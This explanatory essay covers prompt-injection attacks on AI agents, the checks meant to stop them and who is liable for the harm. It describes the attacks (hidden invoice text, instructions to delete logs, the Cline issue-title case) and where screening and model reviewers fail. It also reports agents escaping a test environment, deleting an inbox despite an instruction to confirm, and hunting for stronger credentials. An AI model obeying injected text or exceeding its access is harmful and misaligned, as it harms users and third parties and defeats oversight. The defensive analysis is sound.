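# Required checks before AI agents act, and who pays when an agent causes harm

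## What goes wrong when an AI agent acts on text from strangers?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as sending email or making payments. A chatbot can draft a reply to a supplier, and a person then decides whether to send it. An agent with access to the mailbox and the bank account can send the reply and pay the supplier. Most current agents combine a language model, a system trained to continue text, with ordinary software. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, call such a system an "agent" when it can plan and act toward a goal over several rounds. In each round, the software gives the model the task and the results of the last action, the model writes what to do next, and the software carries it out.

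Those results often include untrusted input, meaning text or files from someone the user has no reason to trust, such as a web page or an email. An attacker can place instructions in that material to make the agent do what the attacker wants. Security researchers call this prompt injection. According to ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, Jon Cefalu reported the first such weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, when language models mostly produced text for people to read. Prompt injection can make an agent take a high-consequence action, one that is hard or impossible to undo, such as a payment, a disclosure or a deletion.

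### Why a model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading

A language model works on one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token most likely to come next. The user's request and the stranger's email both go into that sequence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The software can put labels around the email, but the labels are only more tokens in the same sequence. Developers (the companies that train the models) can teach a model to favour the user's instructions over anything inside the labels, but this training only makes the model more likely to do so and doesn't guarantee it.

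Mixing data and commands has caused trouble before. Early telephone networks carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who could whistle the right tone could operate the switch. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares that history to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command in a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name on a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection almost completely by sending the command and the form entry to the database separately. Widely used language models have no such separate channel. Separation would also suit agents poorly, because agents are meant to act on what they read. An agent that pays bills, for example, has to take the amount and the account number from the bill.

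The NCSC concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches* (Mitchell, December 2025) reported that the agency thought many developers had missed this difference, and that their misunderstanding could lead to major data breaches. Shapira and colleagues are blunter and call injection a structural feature of these systems "rather than a fixable bug".

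That claim is about guarantees, so models may still refuse many attempts. In the same study, a researcher posing as the owner of two agents emailed them to say that an impostor now controlled the owner's accounts. Both agents refused to go along. Less reassuringly, they then confirmed the owner's identity by sending a question to one of the accounts that the email had described as stolen.

Attackers can also keep trying. LLRX, an online journal for lawyers, illustrates this with a busy law practice. If each hostile document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because wording that has failed against a model will probably fail again, while successful wording will work on many victims at once. The 63 percent is therefore not a forecast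 for any particular firm, but a failure rate that would be excellent in a spam filter may still be far too high for a system that can move money.

### One injection from start to finish

Suppose an office uses an agent to handle its incoming mail. An attacker chooses something the agent will read, such as an email, an attached PDF, or a web page it is likely to look up. The attacker writes a routine-looking document and adds a few sentences for the agent, worded as if they replace its existing instructions. These sentences can be in white text on a white background, in the file's metadata, or in a quoted message further down. According to LLRX, visible text also works if no person reads the document first.

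The attacker then waits until the user asks for something innocent, such as going through the morning's mail. The software fetches the document and extracts its text, and the white lettering usually comes out looking like the rest. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's sentences in the same sequence. If it follows the attacker's sentences, the software carries out the action the attacker chose, using the user's permissions. A mail server or bank then receives a valid order from an authorised account. The attacker can also include an instruction to delete the agent's working files, which leaves less for an investigator to find.

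The attacker didn't need a password or a way into the office's computers, just an agent with the right combination of access. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a rule of thumb from Simon Willison, a programmer who helped create the Django web framework. Willison says an agent is open to data theft if it can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent that reads strangers' text and can make payments is open to theft of money even if it has no secrets to leak. ThreatDown quotes a roughly similar example from the NCSC, in which a bank gives its customers an assistant that answers questions and takes instructions about their finances, and an attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an injection in the reference field.

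### Documented cases

The clearest recent case outside a laboratory involved Cline, an AI coding assistant. Its makers used an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort problem reports filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. Any GitHub user could trigger the agent by filing a report, and nothing properly checked whether the report's title was hostile. According to the security firm grith.ai, whose account Krebs on Security relays, an attacker filed a report on 28 January 2026 whose title looked like a performance note but contained an instruction to install a software package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into Cline's nightly release, which went out as an official update.

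The attack installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent, on thousands of computers with full system access and without the owners' consent. Krebs on Security gives no figure for money lost. The attack began with the injection but also depended on ordinary security failures. The people harmed were software developers who had installed an update from a source they trusted. They had no say in how Cline's makers sorted problem reports and probably did not know that an agent did it.

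Shapira and colleagues deliberately produced a wider range of failures. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, chat channels and file storage, and could run commands. One agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number, then disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email thread to be forwarded. Another agent stored a link to externally hosted rules at the request of someone other than its owner, who could keep editing those rules. The agent then shared the link with a second agent unprompted. The researchers had deliberately left the agents' tools unrestricted, and the models used (Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5) now have successors. The study is good evidence that such failures happen in realistic settings, but it cannot show how often they happen.

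The largest loss linked to a victim's own AI tool is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) refers to "a hijacked AI tool". The case is likely to come up in arguments about agents and liability, so it matters how the thieves used the tool.

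Binance published its own account of the attack on 3 November. In June, an engineer on its wallet team was trying to set up an AI coding tool when he or she clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a common program for managing software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and, after several interviews, sent a coding test that contained malware. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that on 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. There they found a credential that let them run their own programs on Binance's infrastructure, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$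 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions, and emptied the first five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes.

None of these accounts mentions instructions hidden in text that the AI tool read. The attackers were working from an employee's own machine, so they could presumably instruct the tool as that employee would. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, saw the tool as the only novelty and said of the other steps, "None of it required a model". Prompt injection remains possible at the step involving the tool, because the published accounts do not explain how the attackers got it to help them, and Radar Digital notes that Binance's findings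 are preliminary and await outside review. On the present evidence, though, the thieves relied on malware and stolen credentials and used an AI tool to help them move between computers, so the $6.3 billion should not be counted as a loss from prompt injection.

Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses in full. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, and Binance will bear the rest of the loss unless it recovers more.

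### Agents that go wrong without an attacker

Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. In late February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the messages in Yue's inbox anyway. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The instruction to confirm was only text in the model's input, and the software did not enforce it. In a larger incident in July 2026, an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

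*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classes both such events and prompt injection as unintentional harm, because the person who deployed the agent meant no harm. It classes the deliberate use of agents for fraud or hacking as intentional harm. This grouping suits the paper's purpose of tracing agents back to accounts, but it is too coarse for deciding who pays. After a prompt injection, everyone else can blame the criminal who caused the loss on purpose, but there was no such person in the case of Yue's inbox. The remedies also differ, because screening strangers' text for hidden instructions doesn't stop an agent from misreading its own user.

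### Who is involved, and what liability means

One of the agents in the Shapira study disabled its own email when someone other than its owner asked it to. Shapira and colleagues ask who is at fault, and their candidates include the person who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the people who built the agent software and the company that supplied the model. Most disputes over agents will involve similar parties. The developer trains the AI model that the agent runs on. The agent vendor builds an agent on that model and sells it, and is sometimes also the developer. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to accounts and data. A third party is someone harmed by the agent who neither built it nor chose to use it. An injection also involves an attacker.

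One company can have several of these roles. For the agent that sorted Cline's problem reports, Anthropic was the developer, Cline's makers were both vendor and deployer, and the programmers who received the bad update were third parties.

The attacker ought to pay, of course. But attackers are often abroad, anonymous or out of money, and the law then has to choose among the rest. It has three main ways of doing so:

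- Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The standard of care is the level of precaution that a court expects of a reasonable person or firm in the defendant's position.
- Strict liability is liability for harm however careful the defendant was.
- Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product.

Suppose a property manager looks after buildings for their owners and pays for repairs from an account that holds the owners' money. It buys an AI agent from a vendor that built it on another company's model, and gives the agent access to the firm's mailbox and the account. The agent reads incoming email, picks out contractors' invoices and pays them. One day an invoice arrives with hidden instructions in it. The agent follows them and sends $80,000 of one owner's money to a thief. No one at the firm reviews the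 payment before it goes out, and by the time someone does, the money is gone and nobody can find the thief.

The client is the third party and did nothing wrong. The property manager, as deployer, bought the product in good faith and trusted it. The vendor and the developer can both say that they never touched the client's account. A pre-action check, a step required before an agent's action takes effect, might have stopped the payment. Software could have screened the invoice, or a person could have been required to approve the transfer. Should the law require specific checks like these before an agent acts on text from strangers, as excavation laws require a call before anyone digs? And who should pay when the harm happens anyway?

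## What can be checked before an agent acts, and how well do the checks work?

The property manager's firm could have put checks at several points between the invoice's arrival and the loss of the $80,000. Software could have screened the invoice for hidden instructions, or recorded that the account number came from a stranger. The bank could have capped the agent's spending. Once the agent proposed the payment, a fixed rule, a second AI model or a person could have reviewed it. All six checks exist today. Researchers have measured how well several of them work, though mostly on coding agents and often at the companies that sell those agents.

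### How researchers count successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Much of the data comes from public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. Attempts made directly in conversation succeeded 5.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 27.1 percent for attempts that reached the agent through outside material.

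*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, He, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which attacks came only through outside material. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two contests used different scenarios, so the lower rates don't by themselves show progress. OpenAI's own figures for its GPT-5.6 models fall in the same range. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in material that the agent reads succeeded in 2.94 to 3.77 percent of attempts, depending on the model.

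The success rate of a single attack understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. VentureBeat cited an example from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a document in which a developer publishes a model's test results. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

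Attackers who adapt to a defence also succeed much more often than attackers do on fixed test sets. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) has results for both fixed and adaptive attacks. On a fixed set of attacks collected from competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against the model in 1.0 percent of cases. An automated attacker that had practised on the test scenarios, and had 200 attempts at each, succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios. Neither test included defences aimed specifically at injection. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get so much practice or so many attempts, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are fair reasons not to treat 31 out of 40 as a forecast.

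### Screening what the agent reads

A screening classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text contains an attempt to direct the agent. It runs after the agent's software fetches an email or web page and before the model receives the text. The software can then discard the text, pass it on with a warning, or stop and ask someone.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a screen that warns the model instead of blocking content in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the classifier flags a file or web page, the software adds a note telling the model to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. If the classifier is wrong, a warning is less disruptive than a block because the agent can still do the work. But the warning is only more text in the model's input, so it works only if the model follows it.

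Anthropic tested its screens with the automated attacker, again giving it 200 attempts per scenario. The table combines results from the September card and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), all with extended reasoning switched on. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Model, task and date of card | Without screening | With screening |
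|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding (July) | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding (July) | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding (September) | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, operating a computer (July) | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, operating a computer (July) | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |

In coding, screening removed between two-thirds and four-fifths of successful attempts. It helped Opus 4.8 much less when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface. The choice of model mattered more than screening, since Opus 5 without screening did better than Opus 4.8 with it in both kinds of task. A firm that added screening but kept an old model could therefore be worse protected than a competitor that upgraded its model without adding screening.

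False alarms are the main way these checks make agents less useful. Zenity Labs' *Enabling Safety in AI Agents via Choice Architecture* tested a method related to screening, in which the agent's own model does the flagging. Models were given an extra tool, labelled as the safe choice, to call when something looked wrong. In one comparison, models avoided the harmful action 80.0 percent of the time with only dangerous tools available, 81.3 percent with an added neutral tool, and 98.7 percent with the safety-labelled one. But when agents had many tools to choose from, they also called the safe tool on about 20 percent of harmless requests. Zenity sells agent security, and the study did not test attackers who knew about the tool.

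If a screen stopped one legitimate invoice in five, the property manager's staff would probably soon start approving flagged invoices without checking them. Screening also looks for instructions, and a harmful invoice may not contain any. The classifier would miss a forged invoice with a believable contractor's name and the thief's account number, a kind of fraud that fooled office workers long before there were agents.

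### Tracking where the data came from

Another approach is to limit what a model can affect if untrusted text fools it. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only fill in values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, labels every value with its origin, and checks those labels against a policy before each action.

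For the property manager, the program might open each invoice, extract the contractor, amount and account number, and make the payment. A sentence hidden in an invoice can't add a step, such as emailing the owners' files to a stranger, because the program is fully written before any model reads the invoice. The hidden sentence might still cause the model reading it to return the thief's account number. But that number would be labeled as coming from an email, and the policy could block the payment unless the number matched the firm's own list of contractors.

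The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks such as handling email and online banking. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the user's request. It has trouble with a request like "do what this email asks" because the steps are in the untrusted email.

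Someone also has to write the policies. If the firm's policy allowed payment to any account named on an invoice, CaMeL would allow the payment to the thief.

### Limiting the agent's permissions

With a permission limit, the deployer, bank or mail provider decides in advance what the agent's account can do, and the system blocks everything else. The limit works even if no one reads the invoice correctly. LLRX advises law firms to give agents the minimum necessary access, prefer read-only operations and prohibit them from sending or deleting on their own. The property manager's bank could let the agent prepare payments but not release them, or cap each day's payments at $5,000. With that cap, the hidden instructions could have cost the owner at most $5,000 in a day, rather than $80,000.

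The limit has to sit in software that the agent can't override, which Summer Yue's instruction to confirm before acting did not.

Permission limits add almost no delay or running cost, but they make agents less useful and take work to set up. Coding agents often run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which they can't reach other systems. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A payment agent can't work in such an environment, because it has to reach other systems to pay people.

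Permissions also tend to be looser in practice than on paper. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent hit a login error during a task and began searching the computer's files for other credentials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another, in which a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Limiting an agent's own account does little if the agent can find and use the password to a more powerful one.

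### Testing each action against fixed rules

A fixed rule checks a proposed action against a condition that someone wrote beforehand. The rule might allow payments only to contractors already on file, or hold any payment for 24 hours after a contractor's bank details change. The software responds almost instantly and always gives the same answer for the same details. The inconvenience falls mainly on honest people whose cases are unusual, such as a plumber who really has changed banks and has to wait a day for the money.

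Fixed rules work well for payments because a payment has few parts: a payee, an amount, an account and a date. Computer commands are much harder to control with fixed rules. A rule that lets an agent run Python, a common programming language, allows nearly anything, because the agent can write a program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

Users write such rules anyway, to avoid interruptions. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed tools like Python, which can themselves run any command. All of these users would have complied with a requirement to have rules.

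### Having a second model review the action

A second model can judge actions that no written rule covers. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, then allows or blocks it. Anthropic first removes the agent's own explanations, so they can't persuade the reviewer to allow the action. It also removes the files and web pages that the agent has read, so instructions hidden in them can't reach the reviewer directly. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system refers the decision to the user.

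The review has two stages. A fast pass returns a yes or no and errs on the side of blocking, and a slower pass then reasons about whatever the fast one flagged. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, the fast pass alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4 percent. But the slower pass also released some actions that the fast one had rightly stopped. Adding it raised the share that got through from 1.8 to 5.7 percent among 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and from 6.6 to 17 percent among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

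The 17 percent is only nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich tested this weakness with 128 scenarios that varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage the action could do. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, or 81 percent, and blocked about 20 percent of the harmless ones. Vague requests probably explain much of the gap between 17 and 81 percent.

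The results look far better against prompt injection, at least when screening and review are combined. Anthropic tested agents using a web browser in 129 scenarios containing attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. For Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 31.5 percent without safeguards to 0.08 percent with screening and review. For Opus 5, it fell from 3.70 percent to zero.

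Anthropic also paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to attack several products ten times in each of 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newer models in auto mode. This is limited evidence that the checks work, because attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average with permission checks switched off. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent would fit the result. Checks made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with OpenAI's automatic review, which OpenAI updated soon afterwards.

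Review can slightly increase computing cost and delay, and it occasionally blocks something harmless, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It can also save people a lot of time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

This reviewer would struggle to catch the diverted invoice. It would receive the user's request to pay the day's invoices and a matching proposal to pay $80,000 to some account. It would not receive the invoice, so it couldn't check whether the account number was the contractor's or had come from a hidden sentence. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem and accepts it to keep injections away from the reviewer. A list of approved accounts would work better here than a capable model.

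### Asking a person to approve

With human approval, the software shows a person the proposed action and goes ahead only if that person agrees. This seems like the strongest check because a person can notice things that no rule or classifier covers. However, each request takes the person's time and delays the agent.

When an agent asks permission to act, people nearly always approve. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97 percent. Most of the requests are for routine commands that deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, an outside research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6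 percent, refused it.

As testers tired, the share of dangerous commands they refused fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, regardless of session length. Testers caught only six that auto mode let through. Having a person also review the commands auto mode allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, but would have kept interrupting people for approval.

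Anthropic wants its customers to use auto mode, so it had a reason to publish this comparison. The testers also worked in a mock environment where they had nothing to lose, and someone guarding a client's money might read more carefully. Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users were not assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

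Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or set the software to stop showing prompts about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The same users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting it 39 percent of the time. The difference suggests that people do exercise judgment when requests are rare and worth thinking about, although they may often reject a plan just because they want a different one. For the property manager, one request a week to approve a large payment to a new account could work much better than a prompt for every email the agent opens. This is an inference from how people treat coding prompts, since none of these studies tested payment approvals.

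The approver also needs something to compare the request with. A bookkeeper who looks at the invoice on screen will see nothing unusual, because the hidden text is white on a white background. If the request shows the account number beside the one the firm paid last time, the bookkeeper has a reason to call and check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

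### What a court or inspector could verify afterwards

If the building's owner sues over the $80,000, a permission limit is the easiest check to prove. The bank's records will show whether the agent's account could release payments on its own and what the daily cap was, and neither the agent nor its deployer controls those records. An inspector could verify the same settings before any loss occurs.

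Fixed rules are nearly as easy if the firm keeps old versions. An expert can run the disputed payment through the rule that was in force that day and get the answer the software got. This also applies to the policies and labels in a design like CaMeL, because the software that compares a label with a policy behaves the same way on every run, even though the models may not. The parties can still argue about whether the firm chose sensible rules, but they can at least read them.

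A log, meaning a record that software writes as it works, can show that a person approved the payment, who it was and how many seconds they took, but not whether they read anything. A three-second approval after two hundred others would be strong evidence of inattention. A firm could also measure its approvers' attention in advance by planting fake dangerous requests, as the coding study did. A log is much better evidence if it is kept where the agent can't write to it, because an injection could otherwise make the agent delete it.

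Screening and review by a second model are the hardest checks to judge. A log can prove that a classifier ran on the invoice and passed it, but not how well the classifier works. Every classifier misses some attacks, so one miss doesn't show that it was bad. In Anthropic's published browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0 percent of the time with no safeguards, 7.6 percent with the company's older safeguards and 1.4 percent with its improved ones. A firm with the older version could have truthfully told a court that it had safeguards against injection, even though they blocked few of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

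A court therefore cannot apply a standard of "adequate screening" until someone names a test and a passing score, and scores depend heavily on the test. In July 2026, the automated attacker succeeded against Opus 5, without screening, in 0.56 percent of coding attempts. In September, Anthropic reported 2.68 percent for the same model, also without screening and with extended reasoning on. The test conditions had changed, partly because the September runs let an older model answer some requests. Under a legal limit of 1 percent, Opus 5 would have passed in July and failed in September.

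## Is it already negligent to run an agent without these checks?

The property manager was probably negligent if an emailed invoice could trigger an $80,000 payment without any check. The case against the agent vendor is harder, and the case against the developer is harder still. In the United States, a person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking too little care, and thereby caused a kind of loss the law compensates. The building's owner can probably prove all of this against the manager. The owner may have no claim against the vendor or the developer, however careless they were, because they had no dealings with the owner and the owner lost only money.

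The details vary by state. The law firm Baker McKenzie finds that few American statutes or court decisions mention AI agents, so courts will reason from older cases. The closest cases involve data breaches, in which a firm's weak security let a criminal harm people whose information the firm held.

### Who has to take care?

The manager agreed to look after the owner's building and money. Anyone who acts on another's behalf has to use the care and competence that people in that position normally use. That duty is the same whether a bookkeeper or a program pays the bills. A recent California law stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to Baker McKenzie, they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

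American law generally requires people to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable physical harm, even to strangers. A vendor whose agent ran a building's boiler would therefore owe care to the tenants. The duty to protect strangers from financial loss is much narrower.

The developer is even further removed from the harm than the vendor, since it sells a general-purpose model that the vendor turned into a payment tool. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model for diagnosing rare diseases, and doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable for the resulting misdiagnosis. The important difference is that the university introduced the fault itself, whereas the model behind the diverted invoice was already vulnerable to injection when the vendor bought it, and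 developers know about this weakness.

### How much care is enough?

The best-known test for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of that precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

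P × L is the expected loss, which is the average yearly loss if the firm ran the same risk for many years. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between the cost of one more precaution and the expected loss it would prevent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the property manager's agent handles 50,000 messages a year and one carries an injection that would cost $80,000. A filter that costs $6,000 a year would cut the expected loss by 60 percent, or $48,000, so reasonable care requires it. The remaining expected loss would be $32,000.

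The firm could also have someone approve everything the agent does. At one minute per action and $40 an hour, approving 50,000 actions costs $33,333. If this halves the remaining loss, it saves $16,000, so the firm isn't negligent for skipping it. But only 2,000 of the actions are payments. Approving just those costs $1,333 and saves the same $16,000, because the thief can get the money only through a payment. Reasonable care therefore requires approval of payments but not of the other actions.

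A lawyer could make a wasteful check look obligatory by comparing it with having no checks at all. If the firm had no filter, for example, requiring approval for every action would save $40,000, which is more than it costs.

Real firms don't know these numbers, but approving payments costs so little that it is worthwhile across a wide range of values. The testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. At that rate, approval after the filter would still save about $4,350 a year, more than three times its cost. If a costly injection came only once in ten years, the filter would save an average of $4,800 a year, less than its price, but approving payments without a filter would save $4,000 a year at a cost of $1,333.

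The whole $80,000 counts in this calculation even though the owner, not the firm, loses it. A firm that counted only its own losses might reasonably decide to buy nothing.

The calculation is different for the vendor, which can develop a filter once and supply it to every customer. If a filter costs $5 million to develop and saves $48,000 a year at each firm like this one, the savings across 105 such customers would exceed the development cost within a year. The vendor would also have trouble explaining why it hadn't required approval for payments by default, which would cost almost nothing.

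Judges rarely give juries the formula. They usually ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors weigh the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of preventing it, though not necessarily with numbers. A jury might find negligence without any calculation if it heard that $80,000 left a client's account and no one reviewed the transfer.

### What other firms do, and what statutes require

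Courts accept custom as evidence of reasonable care but don't treat it as conclusive, so a manager can still be found negligent even if other firms run their agents the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand held the owners liable, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

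Custom is therefore a weak defence where a check is inexpensive and available. Most users of Anthropic's coding agent had at some point switched off its permission checks or prompts, but that wouldn't make it reasonable to switch them off for an agent with access to a client's bank account. Custom is more useful to the owner, because if most property managers required a person to approve payments, a firm that didn't would have to explain why.

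A statute can settle whether conduct was negligent without a court weighing costs. Under negligence per se, a defendant who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if lawmakers meant the statute to prevent this kind of harm to this kind of person. Some states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence, or as a presumption that the defendant can rebut. The plaintiff still has to prove causation and loss.

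Few statutes mention agents, so the owner's lawyer would have to rely on an older one. Plaintiffs in data-breach cases have used section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair business practices, with mixed results. In 2019 a federal court in Georgia let a claim based on section 5 proceed against the credit bureau Equifax. The same year, a federal appeals court rejected such a claim against the grocery company SuperValu because Congress had left enforcement of the Act to the Commission.

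California's real estate regulations may fit the property manager's case better. They allow withdrawals from a broker's client trust account only on the signature of the broker or of certain people the broker has authorised in writing. A program that releases payments by itself is not an authorised signatory. If the regulation applied to the manager, the owner could argue that running the agent this way was negligent per se, even if no one had heard of prompt injection.

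### Warnings and official guidance

A firm only has to guard against risks that a reasonable person in its position would foresee, but a risk can be foreseeable even if the exact attack isn't. By mid-2026 it was hard to call prompt injection unforeseeable. On 1 May, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden prompts cause an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware. In another example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its email and financial systems, and an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to approve payments.

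The agencies recommend filtering for injections, giving the agent only the permissions each task needs, and requiring human approval before high-impact actions. They also say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

None of this is binding, and the document's disclaimer describes it as general material, not legal advice. A court could still treat it as evidence of what a careful firm would have known and done. Baker McKenzie reads it as a sign that companies will have to govern, monitor and explain what their agents do.

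The manager can reasonably reply that the agencies wrote mainly for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and that no small property firm would follow all of the well over a hundred practices they list, which include cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code. The manager can also point out that the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would keep agents away from clients' money altogether, which is stricter than the Hand formula if a few simple checks remove most of the risk. The owner would do better to rely on the advice about human approval, which is easy to follow and fits this payment exactly. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that advice in a notice addressed to individuals, so a small firm can't easily say that it was meant only for large organisations.

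A vendor's warnings can matter even more, because the manager received them with the product. If the vendor warned in the manual that the agent might obey hidden instructions and told customers to approve payments, ignoring that advice would be strong evidence of carelessness. The warning would also help the vendor show that it had taken some care, but it would prove that the vendor knew about the risk, so the owner could ask why the product allowed unapproved payments at all. A developer's published attack rates are similar evidence against it, because a company that has measured how often its model obeys strangers could foresee that it would do so again.

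### "No check would have stopped this attack"

The manager could admit carelessness and still deny that it caused the loss. The owner has to show that the missing check would more likely than not have prevented it, and every check fails sometimes.

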